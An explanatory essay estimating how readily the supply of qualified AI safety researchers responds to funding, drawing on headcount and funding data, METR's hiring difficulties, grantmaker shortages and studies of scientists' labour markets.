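# Elasticity of the supply of qualified AI safety researchers

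## What would it mean for the supply of safety researchers to be elastic?

AI safety research is meant to keep capable AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), evaluations that test models for dangerous abilities, and technical work on governance. Its usual counterpart is capabilities research, which is meant to make AI systems more capable. The two require much the same skills, and many people could do either.

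The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when its price, or some other influence on it, rises by 1%. More funding for the field would add many more safety researchers if their supply is elastic, but would mostly raise the salaries of existing researchers if it is inelastic.

### Employers, and what they mean by "qualified"

Safety researchers work at frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models) such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A few start-ups also sell safety work. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 70 technical organisations of these kinds. An academic objected in the comments that the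 list covers people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations and misses university researchers who do similar work under another label, and McAleese agreed. The count leaves out, for example, someone who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. Such people may well respond most readily to the growth of machine learning, so a narrow count could make supply look less elastic than it is.

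A qualified researcher is someone who can do useful safety research with little supervision. That excludes most people who are interested in the subject or still in training. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a fellowship (a paid programme of weeks or months in which a newcomer does safety research under a mentor), interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many of the organisations had too few senior researchers, who can set an agenda and supervise others, to spare time for training recruits, so they hired people who needed almost no supervision. They trusted a recommendation from a known colleague over credentials or publications. Some found that a three-month fellowship project was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance. These are impressions from interviews conducted by an organisation that trains researchers,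 but they suggest that qualified researchers are hard to count because even employers have trouble identifying them.

The skill they found hardest to cultivate was "research taste", roughly the ability to pick promising questions, cut them to a workable size and decide what to do next without being told. In *My research process*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues that taste can be learned, but slowly. A researcher can find out within hours or days whether an experiment worked, but finding out whether the question was worth pursuing can take months or years. Even a diligent newcomer therefore gets few chances to learn from mistakes. A mentor speeds this up by sharing judgments that the newcomer would otherwise have to learn one project at a time. Nanda adds that taste often transfers poorly from other fields, so an accomplished machine learning researcher who moves into safety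 may not be qualified at first.

Some jobs depend less on taste. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that the team had plenty of ideas and needed people who could get the obvious ones working inside Gemini, the company's main model, without breaking any of perhaps a hundred other requirements. This work is closer to software engineering than to research. MATS Research found that frontier companies fill such posts largely from their own engineering staff. There are many more of these engineers than safety researchers, so supply for this kind of work is probably more elastic.

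### Three elasticities

Let N be the number of qualified researchers in full-time equivalents, w their average pay, and F the total funding for their work. Let S be the amount of safety research and M the amount of all machine learning research, both measured in the same unit, either people or papers.

| Elasticity | In percentages | In logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Wage elasticity of supply, η | % rise in N ÷ % rise in w | d ln N / d ln w |
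| Funding elasticity, ε | % rise in N ÷ % rise in F | d ln N / d ln F |
| Field elasticity, φ | % rise in S ÷ % rise in M | d ln S / d ln M |

For small changes the two columns agree. For large changes, the percentage depends on the direction, since going from 100 researchers to 200 is a rise of 100% and going back is a fall of 50%. Logarithms give the same size of change in both directions. Between two dates, the wage elasticity is ln(N₂/N₁) divided by ln(w₂/w₁), provided nothing else that affects supply changed.

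The field elasticity, φ, determines whether safety keeps its share of a growing field. That share, S/M, grows at (φ − 1) times the growth rate of M, so it stays constant when φ = 1. If machine learning grows tenfold and φ = 0.7, safety research grows about fivefold and its share halves. With φ = 1.3, safety research grows about twentyfold and its share doubles.

The wage and funding elasticities describe how much an increase in pay or funding would raise the number of researchers. The field elasticity φ, as people usually measure it, only compares two growth rates, so it doesn't identify a cause. It could be above 1 because machine learning researchers took up safety unprompted, or because donors spent heavily over the same years to bring them in.

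### How much of the new money becomes people

Spending on researchers equals their number times their wage. The economist Paul Romer (2001) used this identity in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* to criticise American innovation policy. Congress can raise spending, but whether the number of researchers rises depends on supply. If the supply curve is vertical, meaning that the number of scientists is the same whatever the wage, every additional dollar goes into pay. Romer noted that this is easy to miss from inside a single firm, because a firm that wins a grant can hire more scientists by taking them from other firms, which all firms together cannot do. The director of a well-funded safety nonprofit might likewise conclude that researchers are easy to find, when the nonprofit has only hired them away from other safety organisations.

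To get from the vertical case to the general one, assume that all funding pays wages and that the number of researchers grows as a power of pay, where A is a constant for how many people would do the work at a given wage:

- F = w × N
- N = A × w^η
- Substituting for N gives F = A × w^(1+η), so pay grows as F^(1/(1+η)).
- Putting that back into N = A × w^η, headcount grows as F^(η/(1+η)).

The funding elasticity is therefore η/(1+η), and the remainder, 1/(1+η), goes into pay. If η = 0.5, a 1% rise in pay brings 0.5% more researchers, and the funding elasticity is one third. Doubling the funding then multiplies headcount by the cube root of 2, a rise of about 26%, and raises pay by about 59%.

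| Wage elasticity η | Funding elasticity | Headcount if funding doubles | Pay if funding doubles | Funding needed to double headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no change | +100% | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | +26% | +59% | 8 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | +41% | +41% | 4 times |
| 4 | 0.8 | +74% | +15% | about 2.4 times |

By the same algebra, one more researcher costs w × (1 + 1/η). At η = 0.5, that is three times the going salary. If researchers earn $200,000, the newcomer is paid $200,000 and the other $400,000 goes to raises for everyone else as employers bid up the wage. At η = 4, the full cost is only $250,000.

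Real funding departs from these assumptions in ways that affect the result. Some of it buys computing time, which can make research more productive without adding researchers. An employer may also pay a new recruit more than existing staff, and so get more people for its money than the formula implies. Most importantly, the derivation holds A fixed, so money can attract people only through pay. In practice, a donor can also fund fellowships or mentors' time, which raises the number of people able to do the work at any given wage. Such spending can achieve a funding elasticity above η/(1+η), and in principle above 1. Romer drew the same distinction, and thought the United States had subsidised employers' demand for scientists for twenty years while neglecting the supply.

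### The short run and the long run

η also depends on how long one waits. Over a few months the stock of trained people is nearly fixed, and higher pay can do little more than draw in those who are already qualified and doing something else. Over years it can persuade people to train. Romer put the cost of a doctorate at four to eight years of forgone earnings, and pointed out that students can respond to pay only if they know what it is. When a research assistant asked for information from 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering, none supplied the distribution of their graduates' salaries. Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) described the supply of research workers as "quite inelastic".

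Suppose that η for safety researchers is 0.5 in the first year after a funding increase and 4 a decade later, and that funding doubles permanently. In the first year, pay rises by 59% and headcount by 26%. After ten years, headcount is 74% above its original level and pay is 15% above. Someone who judged the decade by its first year would wrongly conclude that the money was largely wasted. But if AI is advancing fast enough, the first year or two may matter most.

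A capable programmer can finish a safety fellowship within months, but the judgment of a senior researcher takes years to develop. The number of junior researchers can therefore respond to money well before the number of people able to supervise them does.

### Why headcount can outrun output

Doubling the number of researchers doubles the research only if the newcomers are as good as the people already there. Often they are not, because the people best suited to a field tend to enter it first. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated this effect for American research as a whole by fitting a model to earnings data. In their model, the average ability of researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. Researchers' share of the labour force has tripled since the 1960s, but adjusted for ability it grew by only about half. Part of the evidence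 is that people who left research for other work earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than average.

The 49% fall does not carry over directly to AI safety, because most of it came from the expansion of college education. Research took a shrinking share of graduates, which slightly raised average ability. If safety takes a growing share of machine learning researchers, average ability would be expected to fall somewhat by the same logic, but the American figure can't be used to estimate how much. In an appendix dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu report that the early patents of American inventors who first patented in the 2010s drew roughly 40% fewer citations than those of the 1980s cohort, after adjusting for grant year. They caution that differences in experience could explain part of the gap.

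In the notation above, if average quality falls by δ% for each 1% rise in headcount, quality-adjusted output rises by (1 − δ) × η/(1+η) percent for each 1% rise in funding. With η = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, doubling funding raises this output by about 15%. With δ = 1, output doesn't rise at all, even though headcount grows. Poor supervision could have a similar effect even if the new recruits were equally talented. MATS Research's interviewees reported that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops.

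The sign of δ is uncertain. Many of the first people in AI safety joined out of conviction, when the field offered little money or status. Very able researchers who stayed away then may join now, in which case average quality would rise with headcount.

### Two expectations

Some researchers expect talent to follow money and attention without anyone arranging it. In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed four people who were fairly optimistic about AI risk, including Rohin Shah. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, Shah's summary of the conversations, reports that the four were relatively hopeful that the existing machine learning community would try to fix the problem as evidence of it built up. Adam Gleave, also interviewed, thought researchers were staying away because the work still seemed premature, and said it would be reassuring to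 see more of them take up relevant problems spontaneously. Shah thought optimists and pessimists disagreed about whether the newcomers would solve the problem or apply a patch that fails on stronger systems. In the 2025 interview with Wiblin, Shah extended the argument to AI systems that do research. Shah argued that much alignment work is so similar to capabilities work that a system able to speed up one should speed up the other, provided companies are willing to spend the computing power on alignment, but did not expect the same of governance work.

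Others think the field is limited by things that money can buy only slowly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and related work in 2026, but sees more promising projects than people to work on them. It argues that a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, from earlier in 2026, reports that money was going unspent because too few people were available to allocate it, and that the funder could hire only so many early-career grantmakers before it needed more managers. A commenter who has made grants for another fund was unconvinced, and named five organisations that could take an extra $10 million. That reply does not settle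 much, because an organisation can absorb $10 million whether or not supply is elastic. If supply is inelastic, the money goes into salaries, and Coefficient Giving does encourage its grantees to budget for higher pay to compete for talent.

If talent follows by itself, the field elasticity should be at least 1 even among researchers without support from a safety funder or fellowship. If slow inputs hold it back, a jump in funding should first raise pay and the number of unfilled posts, then the number of junior researchers, and only years later the number of people who can lead. Both could be true at once. Safety papers could multiply across machine learning while organisations devoted to safety still cannot find anyone to run a team.

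## Has more money produced more safety researchers?

The number of people at technical AI safety organisations roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Funding has recently grown faster. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the field's largest funder, doubled its yearly commitments between 2024 and 2025. Dividing recent growth in people by recent growth in funding gives an elasticity of about 0.25, so 10% more funding goes with about 2.5% more researchers. This estimate is fragile, since other defensible choices of data give values from 0.15 to slightly above 1.

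### How many people there are

Stephen McAleese, who has published the fullest headcounts, estimated in 2022 that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and about 100 on non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives figures of about 600 and 500. A curve fitted to the data on technical work from 2010 to 2025 grows by 21% a year.

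McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and guessed the size of each from its team page, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its publications. The counts for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge show how much can depend on these guesses. In 2022 the centre's website listed 21 research fellows, many of whom also worked elsewhere, and McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) used a conservative figure of 5. The 2025 list has 25, but a member of the centre's staff objected that only perhaps a quarter of those do work relevant to governing advanced AI. Most of the apparent fivefold growth in three years probably comes from a change in who was counted.

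The same problem affects the whole non-technical total. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs on the 2025 list. If the 2022 estimate of 100 was right, they tripled in size on average within three years. More likely, the 2025 list is broader than the 2022 one. The technical figures are safer to use, though they also have faults.

One fault in McAleese's model is that it makes growth look slower than it was. McAleese had no past headcounts for most organisations, so the model gives each one its 2025 size for every year since it was founded, which inflates the early years. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. The technical organisations on the list that were open in 2022 add up to about 400 FTEs at their 2025 sizes, compared with the 300 that McAleese estimated at the time. Reaching 600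 in 2025 takes growth of 26% a year from 300, but only 14% from 400.

The 2025 figure may be too low. It includes only 85 people at the three best-known frontier AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and McAleese accepted that the count could miss many company staff who spend only part of their time on safety. Past corrections have also been upward. The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, well short of what McAleese then found, and the estimate for 2016 rose from under 50 to over 100 between the two versions. Another reader inferred that each new count had picked up people who were already in the field at the time of the last one, and that the true figure for 2025 might therefore be 50% to 100% higher, at 900 to 1,200. But the 2016 revision is weaker evidence of missing people than it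 looks, because it came partly from a change of method. The older model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, cites a much larger estimate of several thousand people from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but that estimate covers everyone working on major AI risks.

Other errors make the count too high. The 2025 table lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It also includes about 90 people at organisations that mostly train or house researchers, such as MATS Research and Constellation, though many of these people don't do research.

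Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026, which is unfortunate, because 2026 is the year in which the money grew most.

### How much money there is

McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects the older figures. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017, and 80,000 Hours estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million in 2019. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, gave $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4 million. These grants total about $80 million, so philanthropic funding roughly doubled in four years.

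Coefficient Giving's commitments then rose sharply, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and supporting people who might work in the field). Its grants for technical safety research alone were about $40 million in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025. A broader tally of its published grants for 2025, which includes governance, comes to about $400 million. Comparing that total with the $40 million for 2024 would wrongly suggest a tenfold increase, because the two figures cover different sets of grants.

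| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding; 2026 is its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | about $350 million | Money it directed, mostly on behalf of donors; 2026 extrapolated from the first half of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250 million | Outside estimate for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and cybersecurity |
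| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30 million | $100 million | 2026 is a plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35 million | $20–40 million | 2026 is a plan |

Some of this money may appear in two rows, because these funders also give through one another. A good part of the 2026 total will pay salaries in 2027 and later, because funders commit money before they pay it out. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

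Governments have mostly given less, except the United Kingdom, which in 2023 announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. McAleese counts 50 technical FTEs there, more than at any other organisation on the list. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, but a quarter of it came from Open Philanthropy. Canada's national programme awarded $2.4 million in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Spending inside AI companies is harder to measure. McAleese once estimated it at about $32 million a year by multiplying guesses at team size by salaries and doubling the result to cover overheads. At the $600,000 per person that McAleese assumed for OpenAI and Anthropic, the 85 company researchers on the 2025 list would cost about $50 million.

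Donations linked to Anthropic could soon far exceed these sums. The company listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company plans to put a further 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. Little of this money is available yet, since many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

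The money isn't all for AI safety, either. The charities hoping for funding in Pollard's report work on global poverty and animal welfare. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but that projection covers every cause and assumes that OpenAI also goes public. Still, if the founders gave their $112 billion evenly over twenty years and a tenth went to safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

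### A rough elasticity

McAleese's fitted rate of 21% a year is 0.19 in logarithms, and the rise in Coefficient Giving's commitments between 2024 and 2025 is 0.74. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.26.

| Headcount growth | Money compared | Funding elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 21% a year (fitted) | Coefficient Giving, technical grants only, 2024–25 | 0.15 |
| 14% a year (2022 count was really 400) | Coefficient Giving, all safety commitments, 2024–25 | 0.18 |
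| 21% a year (fitted) | Coefficient Giving, all safety commitments, 2024–25 | 0.26 |
| 59% a year (2025 count was really 1,200) | Coefficient Giving, all safety commitments, 2024–25 | 0.63 |
| 21% a year (fitted) | Main philanthropic funders, 2019–23 | 1.1 |

The last row allows for a two-year lag between funding and hiring. People hired in 2025 may have been paid for with money that donors committed in 2023, so the growth in headcount from 2021 to 2025 should perhaps be compared with the growth in funding from 2019 to 2023. Funding only doubled over those four years, while headcount, growing at 21% a year, slightly more than doubled. On that reading, supply looks fairly elastic, and the figures for 2024–25 are low only because there had not yet been time to hire people with the new money. But the 2019 and 2023 funding totals come from different compilers, and an error of $10 million in either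 would noticeably change the result.

Undercounting affects the elasticity only if the share of researchers missed has changed over time. If McAleese missed half the field in both 2022 and 2025, the growth rate and the elasticity are still right. The fourth row assumes the 2022 count was complete and the 2025 count missed half. That is an extreme case, but it is plausible that the share missed has risen, because company safety teams have grown and are hard to count from outside.

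Most of these rows also include only one funder's money. Total funding includes company budgets and government money, which probably didn't double in 2025. If those sources had supplied, say, $200 million in both years, the total would have risen by 50%, and the elasticity in the middle row would be 0.47.

If all the money had gone on wages, an elasticity of 0.26 would imply, by the η/(1+η) formula, a wage elasticity of only 0.35, but much of it went on other things. McAleese compared tax returns and found that Redwood Research's total expenses were 3.3 times its wage bill, so about 70 cents of each dollar went on something other than wages. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did mostly theoretical work, the ratio was 1.6. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. Its commitments per technical FTE in the field rose from about $340,000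 in 2024 to $585,000 in 2025, but this was not a 70% pay rise, because some of the money bought computing time and some had not yet been spent.

None of these figures shows that money caused the growth. Coefficient Giving attributes its larger budget partly to rapid progress in AI, which also draws people into safety work whether or not anyone pays for it. Growth in the field can also increase funding, since a funder that receives better proposals gives more, and Coefficient Giving intends to keep growing for as long as it finds opportunities worth backing. More than a fifth of the technical FTEs on McAleese's list work at frontier companies or the UK institute, where philanthropy has little direct effect on hiring.

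A better test would use a change in funding that had nothing to do with AI or the quality of applicants. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 was such a change. Its Future Fund had given an estimated $32 million to AI safety between February and August of that year. If money drives headcount, some organisations should have shrunk or grown more slowly in 2023. McAleese's series can't show whether they did, because it records each organisation as the same size from its founding until it closes.

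Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, which will allow another test of the elasticity. Once organisations have had time to hire, an elasticity of 0.26 would take the technical field from about 500 FTEs in 2024 to about 800, before allowing for any growth that would have happened anyway. An elasticity of 0.5 would give about 1,200, and an elasticity of 1 nearly 3,000. These totals are far enough apart that even a crude headcount in 2028 could rule some of them out.

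### METR's unfilled posts

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests how capable and how dangerous new AI models are, seems able to fund more staff than it can find. Beth Barnes, who founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money it needed, but was held back by a shortage of talent. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 whose headline translates roughly as "can't hire even at $500,000 a year", reports that METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, particularly about how models reason internally, and would have liked the whole field to be ten times larger.

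McAleese had put METR at 31 FTEs the previous September. If the two figures count the same kinds of staff, METR grew by about 13% in eleven months, more slowly than the field's fitted rate. During that time its reputation was rising and its main evaluations were becoming better known.

Still, a vacancy at $503,000 doesn't prove that nobody would do the job for more. METR's president, Chris Painter, said that its salaries are close to those at AI companies but that it can't offer shares. For a researcher at a company about to list on the stock market, the shares may be worth more than the salary, so METR's offer could be well below the going rate. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post hostile to METR, reports that the following month METR advertised for a cyberforensics specialist at $402,048 to $578,583. The top of that range is 15% above the August maximum. The comparison is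 loose because the jobs differ, but if supply is inelastic in the short run, we would expect rising offers with few new hires.

METR may also be selective for good reasons. A company that gives outsiders access to an unreleased model wants people it can trust, and a weak evaluation could do more harm than none. The pool of people METR could hire is therefore smaller than the pool of qualified safety researchers.

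Not every successful hire adds to the field. METR's management has disputed that it takes many people away from other technical safety work. But a reader recognised about half the names on its staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and thought they would probably be working on a related project otherwise. If that is right, METR could double in size while the field grew by much less, as in Romer's example of the firm that hires scientists away from other firms.

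Painter was more hopeful than Barnes about the longer run. If governments or the industry set clear rules for outside auditing, Painter thought, more company employees might want to join, and the field could grow very quickly. That would mean more people wanting the work at a given salary, which higher pay alone can't achieve. A bill in Massachusetts would set such rules, requiring yearly audits of AI companies and independent assessments of catastrophic risk about every four months. But *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that supporters of outside auditing were already worried about finding enough staff. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whose courses cover some of the necessary skills, said that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions an auditor would face. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs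 standards for such audits, thought the problem serious but solvable. Representative Sara Jacobs is working on a federal bill that would have the government do some of the auditing while independent organisations build up their staff. If the laws come into force faster than people can train, the first effect will be more unfilled posts like METR's.

### Too few people to give the money away

The scarcest people may be grantmakers, who find projects, judge them and decide how much to give. One former grantmaker roughly estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work full-time for AI safety. Coefficient Giving told applicants in spring 2026 that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, yet it extended the application deadline because too few people applied.

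There is some evidence that the supply of grantmakers limited the field more than the supply of researchers did. Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff, and its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million. The team judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. If the field had run out of capable researchers, the extra $100 million should have funded noticeably worse projects. But the team was assessing its own grants, soon after making them. Judging grants one at a time can also overstate the field's gain, because one grantee may have hired its researchers from another.

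Earlier, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at the organisation when it was still called Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving. But when the team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. A project is ready only once someone capable has decided to lead it, so a shortage of projects is partly a shortage of senior researchers.

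In 2026 Coefficient Giving worked on approving grants faster and finding more founders. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after their first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that brings top mathematicians into AI safety. Through a programme called Project Tailwind, it also looks for people who could found new organisations, especially among staff at frontier AI companies. Its funding commitments nearly tripled despite the shortage of grantmakers, but it still names staff time as the main limit on what it can achieve.

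If grantmakers are the tighter limit, the elasticities above still hold for money that funders had already committed, but they would mislead a new donor. An Anthropic employee with $10 million to give can't expect the average result if nobody has time to find a good use for the money. Hiring more grantmakers would help, but many of the best candidates are experienced safety researchers, so hiring them would reduce the number of people doing research.

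Some kinds of AI safety work, most clearly political advocacy, still lack money rather than people. Coefficient Giving's main funding partner, Good Ventures, is a private foundation, and American law bars it from paying for election campaigns and tightly restricts its support for lobbying. It has also stepped back from funding some groups for other reasons, including many right-leaning think tanks and many think tanks outside the United States. Because this source supplies more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, a group it can't or won't support has few alternatives. Advocates also don't need years of research training, so an extra dollar would probably add more people there than in technical research. This is little evidence about the supply of researchers, but it does mean the claim that AI safety needs people, not money, is too broad.

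### If AI shares fall

Much of the expected money depends on the price of AI companies' shares. A 10% fall in Anthropic's shares from the listing price would reduce the founders' pledge by about $11 billion, roughly ten times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Pollard reports doubts about how much money will be available, because the sector is volatile. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have so far given away most of their fortunes. Stan considers it a deeper problem that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on how highly investors value them. Coefficient Giving is also exposed to these share prices, because most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic and have moved that stake into a nonprofit.

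The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed suddenly in November, and many recipients of its later grants had to return them. Someone who remembers that year described people leaving well-paid jobs to start safety organisations and finding a few months later that funding was back to its old level and more people were competing for it. The same person guessed that hundreds may have regretted the move.

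Unlike the FTX collapse, a fall in AI share prices would make it less expensive for safety nonprofits to hire from AI companies, because the stock that employees may give up by leaving would be worth less. It would also reduce donations to those nonprofits. The lower hiring costs would be some help to an organisation with money in the bank, but would do little for someone who had just left a company to join a nonprofit that then lost its funding.

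METR is partly insulated from a fall in AI share prices because it takes no money from frontier AI companies or their employees, although it accepts computing time from the companies. This policy protects its independence but also excludes it from much of the expected windfall for as long as the donors work at those companies. Grants that run for several years offer other organisations some protection. Epoch AI has three years of funding approved, so it could keep its new staff through a fall in share prices that would force a group that depends on annual donations to lay people off.

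## What happened to researcher numbers in other sciences when funding rose?

Rapid progress in AI has drawn both donors and researchers to AI safety, so it is hard to tell how much of the field's growth the new money caused. Other sciences offer clearer evidence, because governments have sometimes raised research budgets quickly for reasons that had little to do with how many researchers were available. Economists have studied the effects on pay and researcher numbers. When American physics received more money in the early 1980s, roughly half of it seems to have gone into higher pay. Over longer periods, funding has increased researcher numbers much more, especially in small specialties that could recruit from a large neighbouring field.

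### Defence spending and physicists' pay

US federal research spending rose by 11% relative to GDP from 1980 to 1984, during a military build-up. Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* compares such changes in spending with scientists' wages in the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey. Romer reports that, by Goolsbee's estimates, the build-up raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. The spending probably caused the rise in pay, because Congress was responding to the Soviet Union rather than to a surplus of physicists.

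If spending on physicists also rose by 11%, and all of it went on wages, then higher pay accounted for a little over half of the increase, which implies a wage elasticity of about 0.75. The same calculation for aeronautical engineers gives about 1.1. Both figures are rough. Private employers also paid many of these people, so total spending on them may have risen by less than 11%, which would leave less money for extra staff and make the elasticities lower. But a military build-up may have sent more than the average share of new money to physics, which would make the elasticities higher.

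Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high, because they don't account for researchers' pay raises. Companies that receive no government money also have to pay researchers more, so they do less research of their own. A large donor to AI safety could similarly make hiring harder for a university group it has never funded.

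Research funding that partly goes into wages can still pay off in the long run. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five federal agencies. Increases in non-defence research funding led to more innovation and, eventually, higher business productivity, with an estimated return of 140 to 210%. The study measured research output, not the number of researchers, so this result is compatible with some of the money going into wages.

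### Universities as a bottleneck

Romer blamed universities for the weak response to higher pay. If more students want to study science, a university with a fixed staff has to move posts from other departments, which those departments resist. Universities find it easier to make science degrees hard to finish. Science departments can keep standards high and teaching loads low, while other departments attract students with generous grades. At 21 selective American universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses received an A or a B, compared with 85% in English. Among white students, 21% began university planning to major in natural science or engineering, but only 13% of graduates had a degree in those fields. These figures fit Romer's explanation but don't prove it, because some students may have left science for a subject they liked better.

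American universities increased the number of doctorates they awarded in natural science and engineering from about 12,500 a year in the mid-1980s to 19,000 in 1995. Doctorates awarded to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 a year, while those awarded to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Over roughly the same period, the number of bachelor's degrees in engineering didn't grow. Romer inferred that the shortage lay in undergraduate education, and that universities had filled the new doctoral places from abroad.

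Romer therefore wanted the government to subsidise training directly. It could pay universities to raise the share of undergraduates who complete science degrees, set national exams to check what those students had learned, and fund a new kind of graduate fellowship. Each programme would have a numerical goal, so policymakers could judge which programmes to expand and which to close. Government support had set a precedent in the 1960s, when it helped create computer science as an academic discipline.

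### Students respond to pay, but late

Students who enrol in engineering because pay has risen reach the job market four years later, when they finish their degrees. In the 1970s Richard Freeman built this delay into a cobweb model, in which pay and graduate numbers overshoot in turn, as Freeman and Salzman recount in *Engineering in a Global Economy*. Suppose, for example, that a rise in demand pushes starting pay up by 20%, that each 1% rise in pay brings 0.8% more graduates four years later, and that each 1% rise in graduates lowers pay by 1%.

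| Years after demand rises | Graduates, compared with before | Starting pay, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | +20% |
| 4 | +16% | +4% |
| 8 | +3% | +17% |
| 12 | +13% | +7% |
| Eventually | +9% | +11% |

The first class enrols when pay is high and graduates into a glut. Fewer students enrol in the next class because they see the glut, and pay recovers. If the supply response were above 1% instead of 0.8%, the swings would grow over time. Kuehn and Salzman add that swings in engineering are large partly because firms can't easily replace engineers, so they bid pay up sharply while they wait for more.

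Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, replied that students are less short-sighted than this. Their model has four equations, which the US National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes:

- The wage depends on the number of engineers and on demand for them.
- The number of new entrants depends on the earnings they expect over a career, the appeal of other professions, and the number who entered the year before.
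- The stock of engineers is last year's stock, minus those who left, plus the new entrants.
- Expected career earnings are the sum of future wages, with later years counting for less.

Ryoo and Rosen fitted the model to American data under several assumptions about how students form expectations. Some versions used only current wages, as in the cobweb model, and others used past wages, forecasts of future wages, or both. They concluded that students look ahead. Fewer people start an engineering degree when many others are already enrolled, because they foresee the competition. In the example above, such students would move almost directly to the last row. Ryoo and Rosen also found enrolment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects, which is hard to reconcile with Goolsbee's inelastic supply unless their result describes the long run and Goolsbee's the short run.

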